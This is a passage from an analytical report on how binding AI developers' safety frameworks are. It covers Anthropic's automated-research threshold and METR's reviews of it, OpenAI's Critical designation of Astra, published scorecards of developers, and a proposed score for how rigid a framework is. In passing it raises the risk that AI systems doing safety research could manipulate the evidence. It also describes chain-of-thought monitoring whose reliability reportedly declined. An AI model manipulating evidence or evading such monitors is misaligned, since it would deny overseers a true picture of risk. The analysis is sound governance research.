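| Tests of autonomy on listed placeholder tasks | It used other tasks without amending the policy | Clarified the wording |
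| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | Some lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step | Began tracking the gaps |
| A sixfold safety buffer below each threshold | Tests in one area were not designed to establish it | Replaced the buffer with a general requirement |

Anthropic, judging itself, concluded that all four posed minimal risk. The change of tasks may not have been a breach. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better, and said only that an ambiguity in the policy "could be interpreted" as requiring an amendment first. Whether a coder would record a breach therefore depends on how they read the policy.

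Outsiders know about these lapses partly because the rules were specific enough to make violations clear. If a rule required tests only at "reasonable intervals", a test could not be identified as three days late. A developer that replaces specific rules with general ones will therefore tend to report fewer lapses, even if its behavior doesn't change.

### Defining automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development (R&D) is meant to identify the point at which AI starts to improve itself dramatically. Anthropic worries that other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, could then develop very quickly. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation.

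Anthropic has twice revised the definition of doubling. In version 3.0, AI had to be able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers were unsure whether this meant progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose progress in version 3.1 in April 2026. It called the revisions in that version mostly clarifications, but conceded that this one involved "some substantive changes".

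An example in the policy helps to show how far apart the two readings are. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the computing power they use for training and triple the efficiency of their algorithms. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years in one would be worth

$$9^2 = 81 = 3 \times 27.$$

If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

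Researchers would have to speed up even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms. The speed of algorithmic progress then depends on the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Merely doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithmic progress about 1.41 times as fast, and overall progress

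$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 1.21$$

times as fast. On this model, the productivity reading would set the threshold at a 21 percent acceleration, and the reading Anthropic chose sets it at 100 percent. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Such polls are very loose evidence, but on the productivity reading they would put the company far past the threshold.

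Version 3.4, in July, dealt with a different question. Anthropic might find that its pace was steady, but that without AI it would have slowed down. Let $g$ be the current rate of progress, $g_0$ the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and $g_h$ the fastest rate it sustained before AI helped much. The policy now requires

$$g \ge 2\max(g_0,\ g_h).$$

Suppose the best sustained rate before AI was 10 points a year on some scale of ability. New ideas have become harder to find, so Anthropic would now manage only 4 points a year without AI, but with AI it still manages 10. AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the threshold is 20 points a year, twice Anthropic's current rate.

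Anthropic reasons that a steady trend would probably stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to detect a self-reinforcing one. That makes sense if the danger is speed. But Anthropic also warns in the policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, they could manipulate the evidence. In the example, AI is responsible for more than half of the company's progress, so this danger might already be serious even though the acceleration test is far from being met.

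### Just under two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of July 15, a week after the new definition took effect. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless judged that AI was less than doubling the speed of its research.

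Anthropic was less sure in the unredacted version that the factor was below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private report, calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

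In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement was mild, because most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from its published findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November.

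The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the measurement error. METR made its own estimate from a benchmark index, which combines scores on many tests of ability. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A rough calculation from that interval gives a 35 to 55 percent chance that the true figure was at least 2, depending on how one treats the interval's asymmetry. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

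The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's recently published estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when newer, unreleased models were added. Outsiders could not have made that correction because they did not know the unreleased models' scores.

When the evidence is this uncertain, the outcome can depend on the standard of proof. Let $p$ be the probability that the acceleration has reached a factor of two. A developer that acts only if it thinks the threshold has probably been met acts when $p > 0.5$. A developer that acts unless it can confidently rule out that the threshold has been met might act when $p > 0.05$. If $p$ is 0.4, the first developer carries on and the second stops.

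Anthropic has moved from something like the stricter standard to the looser one. From October 2024, its policy required an affirmative case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds, and it would have been hard to argue that 1.97 was far from 2. Under the current policy, a model meets the research threshold if Anthropic determines that it does. The thresholds also changed, so the two policies are not strictly comparable, but the current one no longer requires Anthropic to treat doubt as a reason for caution.

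### How METR reviewed Anthropic's judgment

Anthropic's policy did not require METR's review. It requires an outside review only if Anthropic has heavily redacted a report and concluded that the report covers a model past the research threshold, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time. Anthropic's conclusion in August that it had not reached the threshold was therefore exempt from compulsory review. The requirement misses the most important mistakes, those in which Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model has not reached the threshold.

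METR has reviewed three sections of Anthropic's risk reports on different terms. In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it made no redactions. However, when a company has a veto, the public cannot tell whether it has blocked critical reviews.

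The November review had better terms. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind the review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

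Even so, readers have to take much of the result on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published alongside the review, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. His argument is reasonable, but it is strongest when acceleration is greatest, which is also when outsiders most need the evidence.

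The review was also slow, appearing 113 days after the date the risk report described. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic had by then made more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed its position in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. In the original, filed on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

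A day earlier, in the technical report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling in the pace of research that Anthropic can "observe or expect", which includes one that none of its present models has caused yet.

Counting expectations is sensible, because benchmarks can only show an acceleration after the research behind it is finished. But it also makes the decision almost impossible to check. METR could test the claim about July against Anthropic's data, but a determination about future models depends on forecasts, and Anthropic had METR withhold the ones METR saw. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it.

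It is unclear why the company changed its mind. New evidence may have persuaded it, or METR's findings may have, which appeared between the second and third versions. Securities law may also have contributed, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If the listing had come a year later, the public might have had to wait for the next risk report to learn of the determination.

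### What Anthropic then had to do

The policy did not require Anthropic to stop or slow down simply because it had met the threshold. Its plans for this level include ambitious research into security against the best-equipped attackers, records of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend). It also plans to become better than the outsiders it pays at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards. According to a footnote, these plans only summarise commitments from elsewhere in the policy and related documents. Most applied, or were already under way, before Anthropic met the threshold.

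Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone, go much further. A developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that not even the most powerful states or its own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.

The clearest new duty is outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, but even this is open to interpretation. It applies when a report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold as a company, through its pace of progress, but did not identify a model that had crossed it. One could argue that every leading Anthropic model is now highly capable, or that none is until Anthropic names one. The same question affects the commitments to delay in certain competitive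 situations. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

A coder who recorded only that Anthropic had met its most serious research threshold would therefore exaggerate how much changed. The record should list the policy's requirement as an outside review and note that it is unclear whether the review is compulsory yet.

### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI used a more cautious standard of proof for its model Astra. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do either when it acted on August 7, 2026. It acted because it "cannot rule out" the possibility, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

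OpenAI delayed its largest training run, tightened its security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new standards. It designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and released it two days later, reserving its strongest cyber abilities for selected testers, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

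Whether the Preparedness Framework required all this depends on when Astra reached the threshold. If Astra reached it only on September 1, OpenAI's August precautions were voluntary. If Astra had in effect reached it by August 7, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI specified some in the same announcement, so it could argue that it met this condition immediately and needed only a partial pause. OpenAI complied on either reading, so the framework allowed it to take anything from no precautions to three weeks of them.

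OpenAI also judged whether its safeguards were adequate, which was the condition for release. One safeguard it described in August was a system that reads a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces as it works, and alerts staff to anything dangerous. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation for Astra described a substantial decline in how well this reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think its other safeguards made up for this, but the framework gives a coder no fixed standard for deciding whether they did.

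OpenAI judged Astra more strictly than Anthropic judged its own models in August, partly because the two companies were assessing different things. Testers can check whether a model can break into a realistic target, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI.

### Restraint that no rule required

On November 30, 2026, twenty days after Anthropic's determination, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company was slowing down. News organisations described the decision differently. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a report that the start of training had moved from November to January. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release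 of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

A coder should record the delay and the pause separately, because they restrain different things. Delaying training slows the development of new abilities. Pausing releases protects the public from misuse, but Anthropic could still use the unreleased models for its own research, which is what the automated research threshold concerns.

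Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's steps voluntary and unilateral. Since version 3.1, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this provision does not require it to pause. The decision also went further than the company's earlier statements. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same.

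If $c_1$ is the amount of caution a developer shows with a rule in place and $c_0$ is the amount it would show without it, the rule's bindingness is

$$b = c_1 - c_0.$$

A voluntary pause raises $c_1$ and $c_0$ equally, so it leaves $b$ unchanged, however much good it does. If a coder added the pause to the policy's score, the score would rise because Anthropic's leaders were cautious at the time, and new leaders could reverse the decision without changing the policy.

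The policy may still have had an indirect effect. Assessing the threshold could have alarmed Anthropic's leaders, or made it awkward to announce that they had met it and then carry on as usual. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay to attribute to this, so it is safest to record restraint that the policy didn't require in a separate column, with its scope, its length and who can end it. Amodei hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. If Anthropic writes a pause of this kind into its policy, the pause can count as a rule from then on.

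It is also unclear whether the decision hurt Anthropic's business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news. The delay may still have been harmful, since investors may have expected something worse or valued the company's reputation for caution. But because the shares rose, the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if restraint clearly hurt its business.

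### Coding discretion

Developers have discretion over a threshold when they could decide either way and nobody could show that they were wrong. Four features of these cases affect how much discretion developers have, and the scale below gives more points when they have more.

| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness of the trigger | Informed readers would nearly always agree | They would disagree in close cases | They would often disagree |
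| Who interprets it | An outside body | The board or another body separate from management | Management |
| Outside review | Required before the decision takes effect | Voluntary, or only afterwards | None |
| Access to the evidence | The public can check it | Outside reviewers can | Only the developer can |

Researchers can measure vagueness by giving several coders the same facts and asking each whether the threshold has been met. If a share $q$ of them say yes, their disagreement is

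$$V = 4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. If three coders out of ten say yes, $V$ is 0.84. The facts should include some invented cases that are not close, such as accelerations of 1.2 and 4. Coders might disagree about 1.97 only because it is so near the line, but if they also disagree about 4, the wording is to blame.

Applied to four of the decisions described above, the scale gives these results:

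| Decision | Vagueness | Interpreter | Review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: tests were late, 2024 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic: research threshold not met, August 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI: Astra is Critical, September 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic: research threshold met, November 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Some of these codes are debatable. Anthropic's research threshold gets 1 for vagueness in August, when the question was whether a measured acceleration had reached a factor of two, and 2 in November, when Anthropic relied on expectations. The November decision gets 2 for review because METR had published its work before Anthropic announced the determination. It gets only 1 for evidence because METR had seen forecasts for a future model. Astra gets 1 for review because OpenAI had promised to let government agencies and outside organisations test it.

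Management interpreted the rule in all four cases. Factor analysis would exclude this feature because it never varies, though it may matter most. Amodei wants the law to require both testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and evaluators inside companies who have access like an employee's. Those measures would lower the codes for review and evidence. The code for interpretation would fall only if the outsiders could also decide whether a company had met a threshold.

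Adding up the codes would be a mistake. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 and its November determination would both score 7, though one concerned a test schedule and the other the possible start of self-improving AI. The effect of each feature also depends on the others. A reviewer adds little if they see none of the evidence, and a vague trigger does less harm if an independent body decides what it means.

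Discretion can also lead a developer to be more cautious or less. Anthropic had the most room for judgment in November, when it decided that it had met its threshold, and less in August, when it decided that it had not. Coders should therefore record how much discretion a developer had separately from whether its decision led to more or less caution.

Coders also need to look for decisions that developers didn't announce. A crossed threshold makes news, but a developer that decides a model falls just short may mention it only deep in a technical document, if at all. Coders who relied on news coverage would therefore find mostly cases where a developer applied its rules strictly, and would miss most of those where it resolved doubt in its own favor. Anthropic's policy helps because it requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether it has crossed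 the relevant thresholds.

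## What existing scorecards of AI developers measure

Several groups publish grades for AI developers. They all had to decide how to treat vague wording, broken promises and revised texts. These are also the main difficulties in measuring how rigid a framework is, which none of the groups set out to do.

One of the first schemes came from GovAI. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Two are about whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, three about whether the company is likely to follow it, and two about whether outsiders can check. They illustrated the rubric only with invented frameworks. They advised against a single overall grade because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. For example, high grades on the other five would mean little if a framework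 failed the first two.

### Grading the text

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. A developer can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion, where 0 means no mention and 100 means the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, and the overall score is a weighted average.

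| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |

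Cohere came last with 8 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 51 percent, which suggests that companies could score much higher by using provisions that already exist. G42, an Emirati company, came third, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite.

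The scores are low partly because developers leave much to their own discretion. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. They also tend to promise to develop safeguards later, so outsiders cannot judge in advance whether they will be adequate. Their documents also contain little detail about governance. Only Anthropic clearly describes an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero for a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Such a commitment would have ruled out the veto that Anthropic held over one of METR's reviews in October 2026.

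Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks suit internal learning better than outside accountability. They acknowledge that they graded whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A developer could therefore score well for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

### Grading conduct

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and watermarking AI-generated images and sound. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 indicators and gives a company a point when its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, show that it did what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI got 83 percent, Anthropic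 80, Google 77 and Apple 13.

These scores measure disclosed conduct. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose this would get no credit, and Wang and colleagues point out that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence.

Other points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92 percent for watermarking, but half of them made no models that produce images or sound, so they had nothing to watermark and had never faced a binding occasion. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps market them. If they would have done so without the commitment, then $c_1 = c_0$ and the commitment's bindingness is zero, despite the perfect score.

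The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses both what companies write and what they do. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence until June 3, 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators. Seven experts graded each company in six areas. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Only four of the indicators concern safety frameworks, and they have the same headings as SaferAI's four groups. Anthropic got a B− in this area. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework, both got a D−. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so a developer can earn credit in this area for rules it did not write.

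### Weakening a framework without lowering its score

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were at work, which allowed them to compare the old and new texts. In August 2025, xAI dropped a promise that outside teams would test its safeguards. It also wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement, where it had earlier promised to do so immediately.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision added the threshold for manipulation but also made several rules vaguer. The company dropped the example of a doubling in the pace of progress from its threshold for automated AI research. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function" and began allowing itself to justify releases by comparison with competitors.

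Both companies lost marks on the criteria concerned. The method can therefore detect a weakening, provided that a criterion covers it and somebody scores the new text. But the effect on the total can be tiny. Anthropic scored 50 percent for its commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. If it lost all of that credit, its overall score would fall by only

$$0.25 \times 0.65 \times 0.20 \times 50 \approx 1.6 \text{ points},$$

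where the first three numbers are the weights of the group, the subgroup and the criterion. Anthropic could more than make up for this by publishing fuller accounts of how its models might cause harm. Raising its score for those from 25 to 75 percent would add 2 points.

Something similar may have happened in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, yet all four scored higher than they had in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous summer. In the table, 4 corresponds to an A and 0 to an F.

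| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |

The comparison is rough, because the institute has since added indicators and some of the pledges may have changed before the earlier edition. OpenAI's letter grade also fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026. Still, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) is mainly about the retreat, which a reader who saw only the scores would have missed.

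GovAI's rubric could even reward a company for weakening its safety framework. Feasibility is one of the criteria, so a company could raise that grade by dropping a promise it would struggle to keep, though its credibility grade should fall. The White House study has less of this problem because the companies cannot rewrite the commitments by themselves. Their scores would change only if they changed what they did or what they published about it.

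### Agreement between graders

Two members of Wang's team scored every case independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. On yes-or-no questions, however, people will agree about half the time by luck. A standard correction for this is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If both scorers awarded points at the final average rate of 53 percent, $p_e$ is about 0.50 and $\kappa$ is about 0.51, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

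Their final scores also contain an inconsistency. They give the average for protecting model weights as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. The whole difference comes from the software company Palantir, which they list among the companies that scored zero but give full marks in their table.

Two researchers at SaferAI divided the criteria between them, and two others reviewed the results. This probably made the scores more consistent, but only one person made each initial score, so we can't tell how often independent graders would agree. Some scores were apparently hard to decide. SaferAI gives G42's commitment to internal audits 10 percent in one passage, 25 percent in another and 50 percent in the appendix. These may be left over from earlier drafts. The difference between the highest and lowest changes G42's total by only one point, but that is also the gap between Anthropic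 and OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about a company and still give it different grades. The institute publishes the average and keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a 2.0 came from seven Cs or from three As, a C and three Fs.

### Vague promises and broken ones

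Stelling and colleagues mark down discretionary wording but otherwise take each developer's text at face value. A developer that promises to test its models every three months and never does would therefore score higher than one that promises to test them "as appropriate". They admit that this can overrate companies with detailed promises and poor follow-through. For example, xAI promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. It still got 75 percent for reporting its risks publicly.

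Grok 4 had also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks in a draft of xAI's framework. xAI released the model in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

Marking down vague wording is still sensible, since developers could otherwise protect their scores by promising nothing definite. Wang and colleagues were less free to do this because they were grading conduct against wording that was often vague. Twelve of the sixteen companies got the point for advancing AI safety research, but at most two got the point for a programme to detect insider threats. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual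 exploitation.

Vague promises did not always help the companies. Only Google and the start-up Inflection got the point for "empowering" trust and safety teams, because the graders looked for evidence that those teams had real resources or authority. When a promise is this vague, the grader has to decide much of what it requires.

Alaga and colleagues treat the two faults separately. Under their rubric, a vague framework loses marks for transparency, and one that the company is unlikely to follow loses marks for compliance. They tentatively suggest combining their three categories by multiplication:

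$$(w_1E) \times (w_2A) \times (w_3S),$$

where $E$ is effectiveness, $A$ is adherence, $S$ is the assurance available to outsiders, and the $w$s are weights. A company with a zero for adherence would then get zero overall, however impressive its text. But these weights cannot affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's score by the same number, $w_1w_2w_3$. To make one category count for more than another, the weights would have to be exponents, as in $E^{w_1}A^{w_2}S^{w_3}$.

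The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can also take broken promises into account, but each of them decides how much a breach should cost.

### What the criteria leave out

None of the four scorecards covers the amendment procedure, reinterpretation and the record of revisions together.

| Scorecard | Amendment procedure | Reinterpretation | Record of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues | No indicator | Credit for clear wording and outside audits | Credit for regular updating |
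| Stelling and colleagues | Partial credit, under oversight | Lower scores for discretionary wording | Changes by two developers described, but no criterion |
| Wang and colleagues | No indicator | No indicator | No indicator |
| Future of Life Institute | No separate indicator | No separate indicator | Discussed in the findings, but no separate indicator |

When Stelling and colleagues give credit for an amendment procedure, the score is a misleading measure of rigidity. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the company's policy, and Anthropic gets 25 percent for board oversight. OpenAI's board can only reverse a change, but OpenAI gets 90 percent because its board has a committee dedicated to safety. These scores are reasonable as grades for oversight of risk decisions in general. Anthropic gets 75 percent on a separate criterion for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, although the company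 only has to consult the trust about changes. Developers also get credit for continuous updating, as a sign of a healthy risk culture, and the criterion does not distinguish between updates that tighten the rules and those that loosen them.

The Future of Life Institute comes closer to addressing veto players in its recommendations than in its indicators. It recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

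Penalties for discretionary wording measure how much room a developer has to reinterpret its rules, not how it uses that room. Anthropic decided in August 2026 that it had not met its research threshold and in November, under the same text, that it had. A score based on that text would have been the same on both dates.

Even a drastic change to the amendment procedure would barely change Anthropic's overall score from SaferAI. If Anthropic allowed its chief executive to rewrite the policy alone, it could lose at most its current 25 percent for board oversight. That criterion makes up 2.5 percent of the total, so the overall score would fall by at most about 0.6 points.

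## Building and testing a score

The existing scorecards do not measure how hard it would be for a developer to escape its own rules. A score for this could draw on the amendment procedure, the room for reinterpretation and the record of revisions. The example below does not come from the published literature and nobody has validated it, but it illustrates the choices that anyone building such a score would face.

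The score has three components, each running from 0 (least rigid) to 1 (most rigid). The formal hurdle ($H$) measures how hard it is to change the framework's text. The interpretive hurdle ($I$) measures how hard it is to change what the framework requires without changing the text. The record ($W$) measures how rarely the developer has weakened the text.

### Coding questions

For the formal hurdle, a coder answers five questions about one version of a framework, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no. $H$ is the average of the answers.

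1. Must a body other than management consent to a change?
2. Is management unable to choose or remove most of that body's members?
3. Must anyone outside the company consent?
4. Must the company publish a change before it takes effect, with time for objections?
5. Must it publish both the differences and its reasons?

Consultation does not count as consent. If no body has to consent, the answer to the second question is 0.

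The interpretive hurdle has three questions, with the same possible answers.

1. Would informed readers nearly always agree on whether a model has met a threshold? ($t$)
2. Must someone outside management confirm the company's reading before it takes effect? ($r$)
3. Can that person see the evidence? ($e$)

The score is

$$I = \frac{t + \min(r, e)}{2}.$$

The formula takes the lower of $r$ and $e$ because a reviewer who cannot see the evidence is hardly a check at all.

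For the record, the coder first decides which documents belong to the framework. The other questions apply to each revision:

1. Did it let the developer do something the old text forbade, or skip something it required?
2. Was the developer obeying the old rule at the time?
3. Would the old rule soon have cost the developer something?

Only the first answer determines whether a revision counts as weakening. The other answers should be reported alongside the count, because deleting a rule that everyone ignored is different from deleting one a week before it would apply.

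### Average or minimum

Suppose framework A scores 0.9 on the formal hurdle, 0.1 on the interpretive hurdle and 0.5 on its record, while framework B scores 0.4 on all three. Which one ranks as more rigid depends on how the researcher combines the scores.

| Method | A | B | More rigid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.36 | 0.40 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.40 | B |

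The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, penalises a very low score more than the ordinary average does.

Framework A could be a policy that only an independent board can amend, but whose thresholds the chief executive can interpret however he likes. Its average is high because the strong amendment procedure offsets the weak protection against reinterpretation. But a chief executive who wants to get around a rule can reinterpret it, as Shinzo Abe's cabinet did with Article 9 of Japan's constitution, instead of asking the board to amend it. The minimum is better here because it measures the easiest way around the rule.

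Averaging is still reasonable within the amendment procedure. Someone who wants to amend a text has to overcome every obstacle, so it makes sense for each one to add to $H$. But a framework's author can choose between amending and reinterpreting it, so a high score for one route should not compensate for a low score for the other.

Tsebelis leaves the choice between routes out of his index because it depends on what the politicians want. For some of their criteria, Stelling and colleagues count the better of two alternatives, which is the opposite of taking the minimum. For example, a developer can get full marks for rigorous testing whether it does the testing itself or has outsiders do it. Both methods are sensible. Taking the minimum suits rules because a second way around a rule makes it weaker, and counting the better alternative suits testing because one way to test a model makes up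 for the lack of the other.

The minimum can still overstate rigidity. In the earlier example of presidential terms, each of the two amendment routes left a five-year range safe, but only a two-year range was safe from both. Chile's constitution has three amendment routes, and Tsebelis finds that no arrangement is safe from all of them. A 2017 attempt at revision through the first route still failed, so reformers do not always find or use the easiest route.

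Taking the minimum avoids the problem of weights, but it assumes that 0.4 on one hurdle is as hard to overcome as 0.4 on the other. If a researcher relabelled the interpretive scale so that A's 0.1 became 0.45, A would overtake B, though neither framework had changed. Shared reference points could make the scales comparable. For instance, 0 on both scales could mean that management can act alone and in private, and 1 that it needs the agreement of an outsider who has seen the evidence.

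Coding errors also push the minimum down. Suppose the hurdles on two routes are both really 0.5 and the coders' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lower of the two scores will then average about 0.44. Each additional route lowers this average further, so researchers should examine the same routes for every framework.

### Using the record as a test

There is a good objection to including the record of past revisions in the minimum. A developer can escape a rule by amending or reinterpreting it. The record is an outcome, not another means of escape, so it should be used to test the hurdle scores instead of being combined with them.

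Suppose framework C scores 0.8 on both hurdles but only 0.1 on its record. The average is 0.57 and the minimum is 0.1, and a reader can't tell from either number that the components contradict each other. Keeping the record separate lets a researcher see the contradiction and look for its cause. The coders may have missed an easier route, or everyone who had to consent may have wanted the same changes, as in Mexico under the PRI.

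Rigidity is sufficient but not necessary for a low amendment rate, so a developer with low hurdles to revision and no revisions on record may have had no reason to change anything. Keeping the revision record out of the score also avoids circularity when the score is used to predict revisions.

The better score is therefore

$$S = \min(H, I),$$

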